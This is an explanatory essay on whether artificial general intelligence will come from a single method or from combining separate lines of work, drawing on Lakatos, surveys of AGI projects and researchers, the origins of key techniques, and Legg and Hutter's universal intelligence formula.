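# Will artificial general intelligence come from one research programme or from converging lines of work?

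## What the claim says and what it is set against

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most or all of the cognitive tasks people can do. Several large companies are trying to build it, and researchers disagree about how it will come about. One claim is that AGI will arise from many lines of work, once engineers have joined enough of them together, rather than from a single project. Different people pursue these lines of work for different reasons, and they include chatbots, robots, cameras modelled on the eye, and programs that keep learning while in use. The rival view is that some group will set out to build a general intelligence, choose one core method, and develop that method until it works.

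### The lines of work

A foundation model is a large model that its developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Google's Gemini family, for example, answers questions, works on mathematics and handles images. The most familiar kind of foundation model is the large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. It stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units act on one another. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop of about forty neuroscientists and engineers, points out that an LLM has only two time scales: long, expensive training and then use, during which its weights do not change.

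A multimodal model handles more than one kind of input or output. If someone shows it a photograph of a fuse box and asks which switch has tripped, it can answer in words. The survey *Embodied AI* (2025) explains that people build such models because a single kind of data carries limited information, which limits what a system can perceive and do. Vision-language-action models are multimodal models that take in camera images and instructions and output robot movements.

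An embodied agent is a physical or simulated system that senses its surroundings, acts on them and receives the consequences as new input. A self-driving car is a good example because its steering affects what its cameras record next. A character that moves through a simulated world and bumps into things also qualifies.

Continual learning means learning new things after the main training without losing what was learned before. For example, a household robot could learn the layout of a new kitchen this month and still find the cups in last month's. Neural networks are bad at this because training on new material tends to overwrite the old, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Fellous and colleagues note that attempts to add continual learning to LLMs have degraded the original training.

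A neuromorphic sensor imitates how a biological sensor works. The main example is the event camera. An ordinary camera records whole frames at fixed intervals, whereas each pixel of an event camera sends a signal only when the brightness there changes. Yianni Karabatis, a doctoral student at the University of Maryland, uses an event camera to film a sheet vibrating from sound, and tries to reconstruct the sound from the tiny movements. Cornelia Fermüller, a computer vision researcher at the same university, concedes in her workshop statement that neuromorphic engineering has so far kept to relatively low-level tasks. The field is far behind LLMs as a candidate for general intelligence.

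### One goal or one method

Someone who claims that AGI will not come from one project is usually making two claims, either of which could easily be true without the other. The first is that the people whose work ends up in the general system were not all trying to build it. The second is that no single technique will be enough.

Google DeepMind's home page gives the company a common goal, "solving intelligence", and lists separate lines of work: Gemini, a video generator (Veo), a simulator of interactive worlds (Genie), a robotics model (Gemini Robotics) and an agent that plays in virtual worlds (SIMA). The laboratory has begun to join them. In October 2026, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a version of the world simulator that users steer with the help of Gemini models. Two weeks later, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented the laboratory's newest vision-language-action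 model.

Demis Hassabis, the laboratory's chief executive, has been open about the mixture. In a January interview, he was sure that large foundation models would be part of any final AGI, but said it was an open question whether they are "a key component or the only component" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*). When pressed, he leaned towards the view that AGI would need one or two more big breakthroughs, with continual learning and better memory among the candidates. A month later, he described foundation models as something like a model of how the world works, with planning and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) built on top (Panda, 2026, *India AI Impact Summit 2026*).

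If a descendant of these systems turned out to be general, separate methods would have converged inside one organisation whose declared goal had always been AGI. So evidence that the methods are converging does not rule out a common goal. The announcements are also only modest evidence, because they show a company combining its lines of work but not how close the combined systems are to generality.

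Breadth can also appear without anyone planning it. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in an interview that abilities which once needed specialised models were "converging to the same general models", and that he would not have predicted this at the outset (Search Engine Journal, *Google's Sergey Brin Sees A Path To AGI But Not Beyond It*).

Brin's use of the word is easy to misread. He means that many abilities are ending up in one kind of model, which is nearly the opposite of combining many kinds of model in one system.

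### Three views and what would count against them

Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence*, an introductory page on the field, divides the large companies' approaches into those that extend deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) and those that integrate existing techniques. Two of the three views here differ in roughly the same way.

The one-method view is that a single core method, developed far enough, will yield general intelligence. Its supporters often appeal to what the AI researcher Rich Sutton called the Bitter Lesson. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, paraphrases the lesson as saying that general methods with a lot of computing behind them usually beat attempts to rebuild human thinking from scratch. Most people have in mind the LLM, made larger and trained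 on more data, but a researcher who thinks LLMs are a dead end and expects reinforcement learning alone to produce general intelligence also holds the one-method view. Either version would be harder to defend if an ability stayed flat through several large increases in data and computing, then appeared as soon as builders attached a component that someone else had developed separately.

People who hold the convergence view expect general intelligence to come from combining separately developed lines of work in one system. Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, proposes in his statement for Fellous and colleagues to give an LLM a body that interacts with the world and fast, temporary weight changes of the kind brains seem to use. He writes that such a system might begin to think and reason as people do. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, would combine different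 parts. Transformer describes his plan as a system that learns by watching how the world works, running alongside another that acts and learns from the results. The convergence view would be seriously weakened if one model, trained throughout by one method, could do what the extra parts were supposed to be necessary for. Sejnowski's proposal, for example, would face a serious problem if an LLM with no body and no new learning rule learned a trade over several months, as an apprentice does.

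Brin reports a weak version of that observation. He says Gemini's main models can now match or beat specialised models in mathematics, and that training on programming helps with mathematical reasoning. This is some evidence, though Brin is describing his own company's product, and most mathematics is written down, so a model trained on text ought to do well at it. He says protein folding still needs a specialised model.

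The patchwork view is that general intelligence will first appear in a network of agents, none of which is general alone. It draws heavily on Marvin Minsky's picture of the mind as a society of simple agents. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025) describes a modern version, the Natural Language-based Society of Mind, in which specialised agents divide up the work and communicate in ordinary language. On the convergence view, the parts end up inside one general system, whereas in a patchwork they stay separate and an operator could replace one without retraining the others. One could test the patchwork view by running the network's best agent alone with the whole network's computing budget. If that agent did as well as the network across the whole range of tasks, the network would not be the source of the generality.

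### What makes something one programme

All this depends on what counts as "one" method, which Imre Lakatos's idea of a research programme helps clarify. In his 1970 essay "Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes", Lakatos argued that scientists work within research programmes rather than testing theories one at a time. A research programme is a series of theories that share a hard core of assumptions, which its members agree not to give up. Around the core is a "protective belt" of further assumptions, which they adjust when a prediction fails. The programme also includes a method for choosing which problems to take up next. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation were such a core. When Uranus departed from its calculated path, astronomers kept the laws and changed the belt by assuming there was another planet. They calculated where it had to be and found Neptune.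 Lakatos called a programme progressive while such changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating when they only explain away failures after the event.

Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, applies this vocabulary to brain-inspired AI in *NeuroAI and Beyond*. He describes a stable core that includes artificial neural networks, control systems and learning from feedback, and a "belt" of hypotheses that researchers keep revising. With a core this wide, a chatbot, a walking robot and a network that processes event-camera data could all belong to one programme, which would make the one-method view true almost by definition. But if the core is something narrower, such as predicting the next token of a text, then today's chatbots already come from more than one programme, since their developers also train them by reinforcement learning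 and connect them to search engines and other tools. Bennett (2025) instead divides the field into two basic tools for building adaptive systems, search and approximation. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, used both, searching through possible moves and relying on neural networks to estimate which were worth searching.

There may be no single right level of detail at which to count lines of work. A workable rule is to count something as a separate line when it brings its own way of learning, and as part of an existing line when it brings only new data. Feeding images to a transformer (the network design behind nearly all LLMs) then extends one method, while adding a memory that rewrites itself during use, by a rule the original model never had, joins two. Lakatos's test can then help assess whether the combination is an advance, which the counting rule doesn't cover. If the added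 memory only repairs the failure that prompted it, its builders have just patched the old programme. If it leads them to expect other new abilities, and these appear, the combination is a real advance.

### Two readings of AGI

The term AGI also needs defining. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought "we're there". Neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others present systems still lack essential faculties.

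Two meanings of "artificial general intelligence" matter most here. Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester who works on continual learning, describes them in a statement for Fellous and colleagues and at greater length in his essay *Retiring “AGI”*. In the 2000s, he writes, the term meant a machine with human-like generality, one that could learn new tasks, carry knowledge from one field to another and cope with unfamiliar situations. By the 2020s, most companies used it for highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Kanan thinks these are different goals and that pursuing economic automation does not lead to human-like minds. He thinks researchers should drop the term because it hides this difference, and he predicts that serious researchers will do so within a decade.

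Kanan bases his case on how LLMs work. They have no goals of their own, and they act only when a programmer runs them in a loop that supplies tools and permissions. They do not learn from experience, because a conversation only adds text to a growing document and does not change the weights. They have learned mostly from text, without acting and seeing the results. They cannot reliably identify what they do not know. They also think by producing tokens, whereas a person can try out an idea silently and discard it. Kanan thinks longer reasoning traces change none of this, because the same mechanism produces them.

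Kanan argues that a human-like mind would need to learn continually as its normal state, simulate outcomes privately, tie its concepts to perception and action, know its own limits, and have a sense of self with goals that persist. It could develop in a simulated world instead of a robot body, provided it can choose what to attend to and what to learn next. He expects the first such systems by the mid-2030s and says they will not be LLMs.

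The distinction looks sounder than the forecast. Some items on Kanan's list describe current products, and it is hard to tell which are limits of the method itself. Hassabis treats continual learning as an unsolved research problem and expects foundation models to remain central once someone solves it. The argument from next-token prediction is also weaker than it was, because developers now also train models with human feedback and with reinforcement learning on specific tasks. Rewarding a system for finishing tasks could lead to goal-directed behaviour, though nobody has shown that it produces lasting goals or a self.

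One can also accept that there are two goals but deny that the routes to them are separate. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes high-performing AGI from a machine with genuine understanding, much as Kanan does, but predicts that engineers who pursue the first will have to solve many of the problems of the second, such as learning from little data and working across several senses. Their results would then serve as "body parts" for a mind that still needed an overall design.

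The answer to the title question may well differ between the two readings. For economic automation, a system qualifies by the work it does, however it is built. A scaled-up LLM with tools could qualify, and so could a patchwork of specialist systems. If "work" includes plumbing and nursing, robots become relevant again. Human-like generality requires a learner that applies what it learned in one field to the next. A patchwork could meet that standard only if it learned this way as a whole, and having a specialist for each job would not be enough. Kanan's requirements also come from lines of work that have developed largely separately, which favours the convergence view unless one method turns out to meet them all. Someone could consistently expect a single method to take over most office work and still think that a machine that learns as people do will require several.

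## Who has aimed at general intelligence, and where today's general models came from

### How AGI became a field

General intelligence was the original aim of AI research. In 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed the Dartmouth College workshop that gave the field its name. They conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. Programs that did one thing well proved much easier to build, and most researchers settled for those, partly to protect their reputations. According to *Future of AI Research*, a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), the field went through several "winters" after promising too much. Its researchers learned not to speculate about the future, and many who worked on machine learning avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence".

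People who still wanted the original goal needed another name for it. Mark Gubrud had used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, but few people noticed. About five years later, Ben Goertzel was looking for a title for a book of essays on thinking machines, and his former colleague Shane Legg suggested the same term. Legg later co-founded DeepMind, now Google DeepMind.

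Goertzel and others held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006. An annual conference has met since 2008, and a journal began in 2009. The group also had contact with mainstream researchers. Rich Sutton, who later wrote "The Bitter Lesson", gave a keynote at the 2010 conference, and the 2011 conference met at Google's headquarters. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, was the keynote speaker in August 2014.

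### Two counts of AGI projects

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, made the first attempt to list everyone trying to build AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 projects, most in universities or companies. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated the survey with a wider search and found 72 projects in 37 countries.

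They began with the 2017 list and their own knowledge, took suggestions from readers, and went through recent issues of the AGI journal and the conference proceedings. They also ran keyword searches on Google, the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub. A project counted if it called its work AGI, or if it was trying to build something that people regard as AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence. It also had to have shown some sign of activity in the previous three years, and a blog post was enough. They listed separately the projects that announced a focus on AGI but did little other work on it.

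Most of the growth from 45 to 72 projects comes from better searching. When Fitzgerald and colleagues applied their new methods to 2017, they found that 70 projects had been active then, so the real number had hardly changed. The 72 were also not all independent, since many shared staff or a parent organisation, and Goertzel led two of them.

The list was compiled for policy research and does not classify the projects by technical approach, but they had little in common. Soar, ACT-R and Sigma are cognitive architectures, which specify memory, attention and decision-making as parts of one design, usually based on human psychology. Cyc is a huge store of common-sense facts and rules that people have written by hand since 1984. NARS is a reasoning system for a machine that never has enough knowledge or time. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which no real computer could run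 in full. Blue Brain, in Lausanne, set out to simulate brain tissue in detail. DeepMind and OpenAI used deep learning.

The four largest projects were Blue Brain, the Human Brain Project, DeepMind and OpenAI. Brain simulation seemed about as promising as deep learning if judged by headcount in 2020. Both brain projects have since ended without producing a general intelligence.

The survey has one serious gap for the question of where general intelligence comes from. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out every project that worked only on deep learning and related techniques, unless its stated goal was to build AGI. This was sensible, because deep learning groups were too numerous to survey individually and would have swamped the other projects. But if general abilities can emerge from work that nobody directed at them, the excluded groups are where one would look. Google Brain, the research group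 that did much of the work on the transformer, is not among the 72 projects. The survey therefore describes the people who declared the goal, and we cannot use it to judge whether they were more likely to reach it than the people who did not.

The paper also notes that its search was mainly in English and used only public information, so 72 is a lower bound. Because it relies on stated goals, hardly any company on its list appears to be motivated by profit.

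### Who states the goal now

AGI was once the goal of small projects, but by 2023 some of the best-funded companies in the field were pursuing it. According to *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said they aimed to build AGI. The Chinese company DeepSeek also states this aim. Some of the wording has since changed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI", and in 2025 Meta named its new research division after superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. OpenAI's president, as the previous section described, thinks the goal has already been reached.

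Several researchers have left the large laboratories since 2024 to pursue different methods. LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which works on world models, systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change. AMI stands for "advanced machine intelligence", and LeCun dislikes the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialised. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, co-founded World Labs in 2024 to build models of three-dimensional space. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence to pursue reinforcement learning from a system's own experience. Physical Intelligence, also founded in 2024, aims to build one model that can control many kinds of robot. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, founded the same year, has disclosed very little about its method, though it has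 said a great deal about its goal.

Several of these companies are each relying on a single method, so the variety among them does not by itself support the convergence view. Silver expects reinforcement learning to provide most of what general intelligence needs, and would presumably be surprised if robotics or language modelling contributed equally. The field still has five rival methods, which would converge if a later system needed what two or three of the companies had built. LeCun comes closest to expecting this, because his plan combines separately trained parts from the outset.

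### Eight ingredients and their makers

We can test more directly how much the people who aimed at AGI contributed by looking at where the ingredients of today's most capable models came from. Companies no longer publish the full designs of their best systems, so we trace each of the eight ingredients below to the best-documented product or paper behind it.

The hardware came from video games. To draw a moving scene, a computer has to do the same simple arithmetic for many points at once, and Nvidia sold its GeForce 256 chip for this purpose in 1999. Training a neural network also consists mostly of simple arithmetic done in parallel. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on two gaming cards and won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The computer scientist Sara Hooker calls this sort of luck a "hardware lottery". *Stop treating 'AGI' as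 the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) later extended the idea to the choice of goals.

The learning rule is older. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published "Learning representations by back-propagating errors" in 1986. Their procedure compares the network's output with the desired output, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. They wanted to show that a network could discover useful internal features by itself. Rumelhart was a psychologist, and much of the early work with the method was on models of human thought.

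Attention and the transformer both came from machine translation. In 2014, translation networks encoded a whole sentence as one fixed-length list of numbers, which worked badly for long sentences. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio introduced attention, which let the network keep a separate list for each word and calculate, for every word it produced, how much weight to give each word of the original. Such networks still had to read a sentence one word at a time. In "Attention Is All You Need" (2017), Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, which relied on attention alone and could process all the words of a sentence at once during training. They tested it on translation into German and French and on a grammar task. They hoped to extend it to images, audio and video, but did not mention general intelligence.

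In 2018, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a transformer to predict the next token in about 7,000 unpublished books, then adapted it to separate tasks such as answering questions. It beat the best earlier results on nine of the twelve tasks. In their paper on its successor, GPT-2, they wrote that they wanted to move towards more general systems that would not need new labelled examples for every task. Engineers at IBM had already used next-word prediction decades earlier to help a speech recogniser choose between words that sound alike.

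Learning from human preferences came out of safety research. Some goals, such as a backflip, are easy to recognise but hard to write down as a formula. Paul Christiano and colleagues from OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. They trained one network to predict people's choices and a second to produce behaviour that the first predicted people would prefer, and the robot learned to do a backflip. Legg, who had suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, co-wrote the paper, which appeared in June 2017, the same month as the transformer. Laboratories later applied the same procedure to chatbots, using pairs of answers instead of clips.

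Training on images and text together has a less obvious origin in medical imaging. OpenAI's CLIP (2021) learned to match 400 million pictures with their captions, and could then recognise things for which it had no labelled examples. OpenAI describes it as a simplified version of ConVIRT, a method that Yuhao Zhang and colleagues at Stanford developed in 2020. ConVIRT learned from medical images and the reports doctors write about them, because expert labels for such images are expensive.

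The newest of the eight is reinforcement learning for reasoning. OpenAI introduced it with its o1 model in September 2024 but published few details. DeepSeek described its own version in January 2025. The model writes several solutions to a mathematics or programming problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek begins its paper by saying that language models are closing the gap to AGI.

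| Ingredient | Makers | Stated purpose | Were they aiming at AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics processors | Nvidia, 1999 | Drawing scenes in video games | No |
| Backpropagation | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986 | Letting networks find useful features | Unclear; the term did not exist |
| Attention | Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014 | Translating long sentences | Not according to the paper |
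| Transformer | Vaswani and colleagues, 2017 | Faster and better translation | Not according to the paper |
| Learning from human preferences | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Teaching goals that are hard to specify | Yes, both companies were |
| Large-scale language modelling | Radford and colleagues, 2018 | One model for many language tasks | Yes, the company was |
| Image-text training | Zhang and colleagues, 2020; OpenAI, 2021 | Medical images; then recognition without fixed labels | Stanford no, OpenAI yes |
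| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | OpenAI, 2024; DeepSeek, 2025 | Better answers in mathematics and programming | Yes, both companies were |

The hardware, the learning rule and the network design came from people who were working on something else, or at least said they were. The companies that aimed at AGI mostly contributed training methods, and they paid for very large training runs. This supports one of the previous section's two claims, that the people whose work ends up in a general system need not all have been trying to build one. It gives only limited support to the other claim, that no single technique will be enough. Current models learn both by predicting text and by earning rewards, but in both cases backpropagation adjusts the weights of a single network, so a supporter of the one-method view could call this one method with two kinds of feedback.

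The table is limited evidence, because its pattern partly reflects when the companies were founded. DeepMind dates from 2010 and OpenAI from 2015, so companies of this kind could hardly have supplied the older ingredients. The transformer is the most informative row, because both companies existed by then and had strong researchers, but a translation project developed it first.

A paper's stated purpose is also poor evidence of its authors' hopes. Bengio gave his keynote at the AGI conference about a month before the attention paper appeared, and in 2007 he and LeCun published the essay "Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI". A coder who judged by the authors' ambitions could reasonably change that row to "yes". One who judged by individual researchers instead of their employers might change several OpenAI rows in the other direction.

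The table was also drawn up in hindsight and includes only ingredients that worked. Most of the 72 AGI projects of 2020 contributed to none of the eight, but this doesn't show that aiming at AGI is unproductive, because nearly all of the thousands of deep learning groups without that aim contributed to none either. Per researcher, the declared AGI companies may well have done better than anyone else. A fairer study would choose its ingredients by a fixed rule, such as the most-cited methods in published model reports, and have two people classify them independently. It would also need a limit on how far back to trace each method, since almost every method has an ancestor. The core of backpropagation, for instance, appears in a 1970 thesis by the Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa on how rounding errors build up in a calculation.

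### A shared goal without a shared core

The 72 projects mostly lack the two things Lakatos looked for in a research programme, a protected core of assumptions and a shared way of choosing problems. The builders of Cyc assumed that common sense has to be written down, while OpenAI's researchers assumed that a network could learn it from text. When Cyc gave a silly answer, its builders added the missing facts. Blue Brain's researchers would have had no reason to care about that answer, because their next problem was how a particular group of neurons is connected. The projects all assume that a computer can have general intelligence, but most AI research shares that assumption, and it does not help anyone decide what to do next.

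AGI research as a whole looks like several programmes with one goal. Large-scale deep learning is a much better candidate for a single programme. Its core claim is roughly that a neural network, trained by gradual correction, will gain abilities as its size, data and computing grow. Its researchers choose problems by finding whatever stops the next increase from improving the network, then work to remove it. The programme has also produced the kind of prediction Lakatos asked for. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's final prediction error from much smaller models. This was a success, but a low error in predicting text falls short of general intelligence, and the forecast did not cover which abilities would come with it.

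Reinforcement learning for reasoning is hard to classify. If it is an adjustment in the protective belt, the programme continues. But it brings its own way of learning, so by the counting rule in the previous section it is a separate line of work that has joined the first. I don't expect the two sides to settle this by examining the models, because they agree about how the models work and disagree about what counts as one programme.

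The projects may not even share a goal. Fitzgerald and colleagues found that most wanted AGI either to benefit humanity or to advance knowledge, but these motives reveal little about what the projects meant by AGI. Under the two readings of AGI described earlier, quite different systems would count as success.

### What AI researchers thought in early 2025

Between summer 2024 and spring 2025, Francesca Rossi, then AAAI's president, led a panel of 24 experienced researchers who wrote the society's report on the future of the field. They also surveyed the wider AAAI community and received 475 responses. About 67% of respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

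The survey asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, and 76% of respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) quotes the report's finding that 77% put "designing AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of "the direct pursuit of AGI", which 23% preferred.

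The 76% figure is the one people usually cite, often as a verdict on chatbots, as in The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The question was about scaling up all current approaches, so the result is broader than that headline because it covers more than language models, but weaker because it covers only scaling. Someone who expects AGI to come from a single undiscovered method would have answered "unlikely", as would someone who expects it to come from combining six existing ones. The result counts against the version of the one-method view that relies on scaling a current method, but it doesn't favour either of these alternatives.

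Other answers come closer to supporting the convergence view. The panel asked what minimum share of symbolic techniques, meaning explicit rules and logic, a system would need to reach human-level reasoning. About 62% of those who answered said at least half, and about 77% thought it very important to integrate learning with reasoning methods. On embodiment, 75% agreed that it matters for the future of AI research. But respondents could choose their topics. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and only 31% answered those on embodiment, and AAAI warns that the embodiment group was self-selected. People who work on robots are more likely to answer questions about embodiment and to think it important. If the AGI questions were also optional, the 76% rests on fewer than 475 people too.

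The choice between safety and AGI is also odd, because most people at the companies pursuing AGI would say that they too want an acceptable balance of risks and benefits. The Decoder reports that 70% of the same respondents opposed halting research until safety mechanisms were in place, while 82% wanted AGI developed by private companies to be under public control. Most respondents seem not to have regarded AGI as the main purpose of their field, but the 77% figure does not show that they opposed building it.

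It would help to know how typical these people are. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues ran a much larger survey. They invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, 77% of them from universities and research organisations. Surveys of this kind seem to normally have low response rates and heavily academic samples. University researchers have less access to the largest models and perhaps more reason to hope that scale will not be enough, but company researchers have shares in their employers, so there is no obviously neutral group to ask.

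DeepSeek published its reasoning method while the panel was still at work, and training of this kind has since become standard at the leading laboratories. Whether it counts as "scaling up current approaches" depends on how each respondent understood the phrase. Respondents who took it to mean only larger models and more text could say their doubt was justified, because the laboratories did need something else. But if they took it to mean deep learning in general, they would have to admit that the approach has gone further than many critics expected. According to The Decoder, the panel saw fundamental weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning, memory of particular events and causal reasoning. This list is more useful than the percentage because readers can check each weakness against later systems.

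AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) announced in December that AAAI had chosen AGI as the topic of the first video discussion based on the report, with senior researchers Holger Hoos, Eric Horvitz and Stuart Russell as the panellists. The discussion did not repeat the poll, and the 76% should be cited with its date because the respondents answered about a year and a half before the release of GPT-6 Astra and the claims that AGI had arrived.

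### Whether AGI should be the goal

Some researchers would rather the field dropped general intelligence as a goal. Blili-Hamelin and fifteen colleagues from universities, companies and non-profit groups made the most detailed case for this at a leading machine learning conference in 2025. They describe six "traps" in how researchers set goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

Several of the traps come from vagueness. When everyone uses the same word, people assume that they agree, which the paper calls the illusion of consensus. Its best example is OpenAI, whose public definition of AGI is the economic one. According to press reports, however, an agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. A vague goal also produces poor science, because almost any result can count as progress towards it. The paper criticises researchers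 for often running exploratory experiments and then presenting them as tests of a hypothesis that the method was bound to confirm. "Generality" is vague too, with eight meanings identified in the literature, including doing many tasks, coping with unfamiliar data and accepting many kinds of input. Researchers who promise generality without choosing a meaning are putting off decisions that will be harder to make later, which the paper calls generality debt.

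The remaining traps concern power and values. Any definition of intelligence includes a judgement about which abilities are worth having, and researchers who treat it as purely technical hide that judgement. In the "goal lottery", money and luck can establish a goal that has little merit. The paper notes that industry once poured money into expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, while deep learning spent decades out of favour for reasons that proved mistaken. Finally, when progress depends on enormous amounts of computing, the few companies that can afford it set the direction, and other disciplines and affected communities have little say. In place of AGI, the paper calls for many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people.

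Blili-Hamelin and colleagues answer the objection that the field could keep AGI as its goal and define it better. Their example is a 2023 proposal by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who replaced the single threshold with levels, much as engineers grade self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that such work reduces some of the problems and that they cannot rule out that more of it will succeed. But they reply that people want AGI as a goal because it offers one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They add that the term now attracts hype however carefully people define it, and that if the field must have a single aim, it should be to support and benefit people.

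I think the best reply is the history of GPT-2. When OpenAI's researchers tested it on translation from English to French in 2019, it scored 5 on BLEU, the usual measure of similarity to human translations. The transformer had scored about 41 two years before. A group focused on translation would have had good reason to abandon GPT-2. OpenAI's researchers cared that it could translate at all without having been trained to, and they built a larger model. Researchers with a broad goal can justify continuing to work on a system that is mediocre at many things, which those with a narrow goal would tend to abandon.

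This reply shows that the goal was useful, but perhaps not that it was necessary. Google's researchers published BERT only months after OpenAI's first GPT model. BERT was also a transformer trained on general text and then adapted to many tasks, and the researchers' stated aim was better language understanding. "One model for many language tasks" is the kind of specific goal that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend, and it would have led to much of the same work.

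Their case seems strongest on definitions and evidence. A company that announces AGI without saying what it means has told the public almost nothing, and researchers could fix this right away by naming the abilities they are testing. I am less convinced that the goal itself makes the field too uniform. The 72 projects of 2020 all aimed at AGI and used very different methods. The field concentrated on large neural networks as they succeeded and money followed. If commercial success is the main cause, giving up AGI as a goal would make many papers clearer but would do little to give people with other methods more computing power.

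## Theoretical arguments for one core method or many parts

The origins of today's AI methods cannot show whether general intelligence needs one mechanism or several, because a method's inventors may not have foreseen its later uses. Some researchers have turned to theoretical arguments instead. Several of these arguments are good, but most support a narrower claim than either the one-method view or the convergence view.

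### A formula for general intelligence

The most precise argument for a single core starts from a definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took experts' informal definitions of intelligence and reduced them to one idea, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Marcus Hutter had already devised AIXI, the ideal agent on the 2020 list of projects. He and Legg wrote the idea as a formula:

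Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The agent, π, can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. The environment, μ, such as a game or a maze, receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Σ adds up the results over every such environment that a computer could in principle simulate. The total, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

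The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with every extra bit of complexity. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They point out that intelligence tests already rely on this principle. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits all four numbers and gives 58.

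A toy case with two environments shows how this works. In the first, one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. The second is chess. Suppose perfect play earns a total of 1 in each, and the shortest program is 3 bits long for the alternation game and 10 bits long for chess. (Real programs would be much longer.) The weights are then 1/8 and 1/1,024.

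| Agent | Reward in alternation game | Reward in chess | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | 0 | 1 | 0.0010 |
| Simple learner | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1125 |
| Both of these, with a switch between them | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1135 |
| One network that has learned both games | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1135 |

The simple learner scores over a hundred times as much as the chess program. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very basic learning agent because it could only play chess. The bottom two rows matter most for the dispute about parts, because an agent made of two specialists and a switch gets the same score as a single network. The formula measures only what an agent achieves, and Legg and Hutter deliberately place no limits on how the agent works inside.

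Hard problems also count for little in the toy case, where adding perfect chess to the simple learner raises its score by less than 1%. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises the same objection to the full intelligence measure, because almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but the few at or below 100 bits determine almost the whole score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

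### From the formula to a machine

AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score on the formula, supports the case for one core method because it follows a single principle. It considers every computable environment it could be in, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with the history so far, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. If universal intelligence is what people mean by general intelligence, then general intelligence does not have to be a collection of separate faculties.

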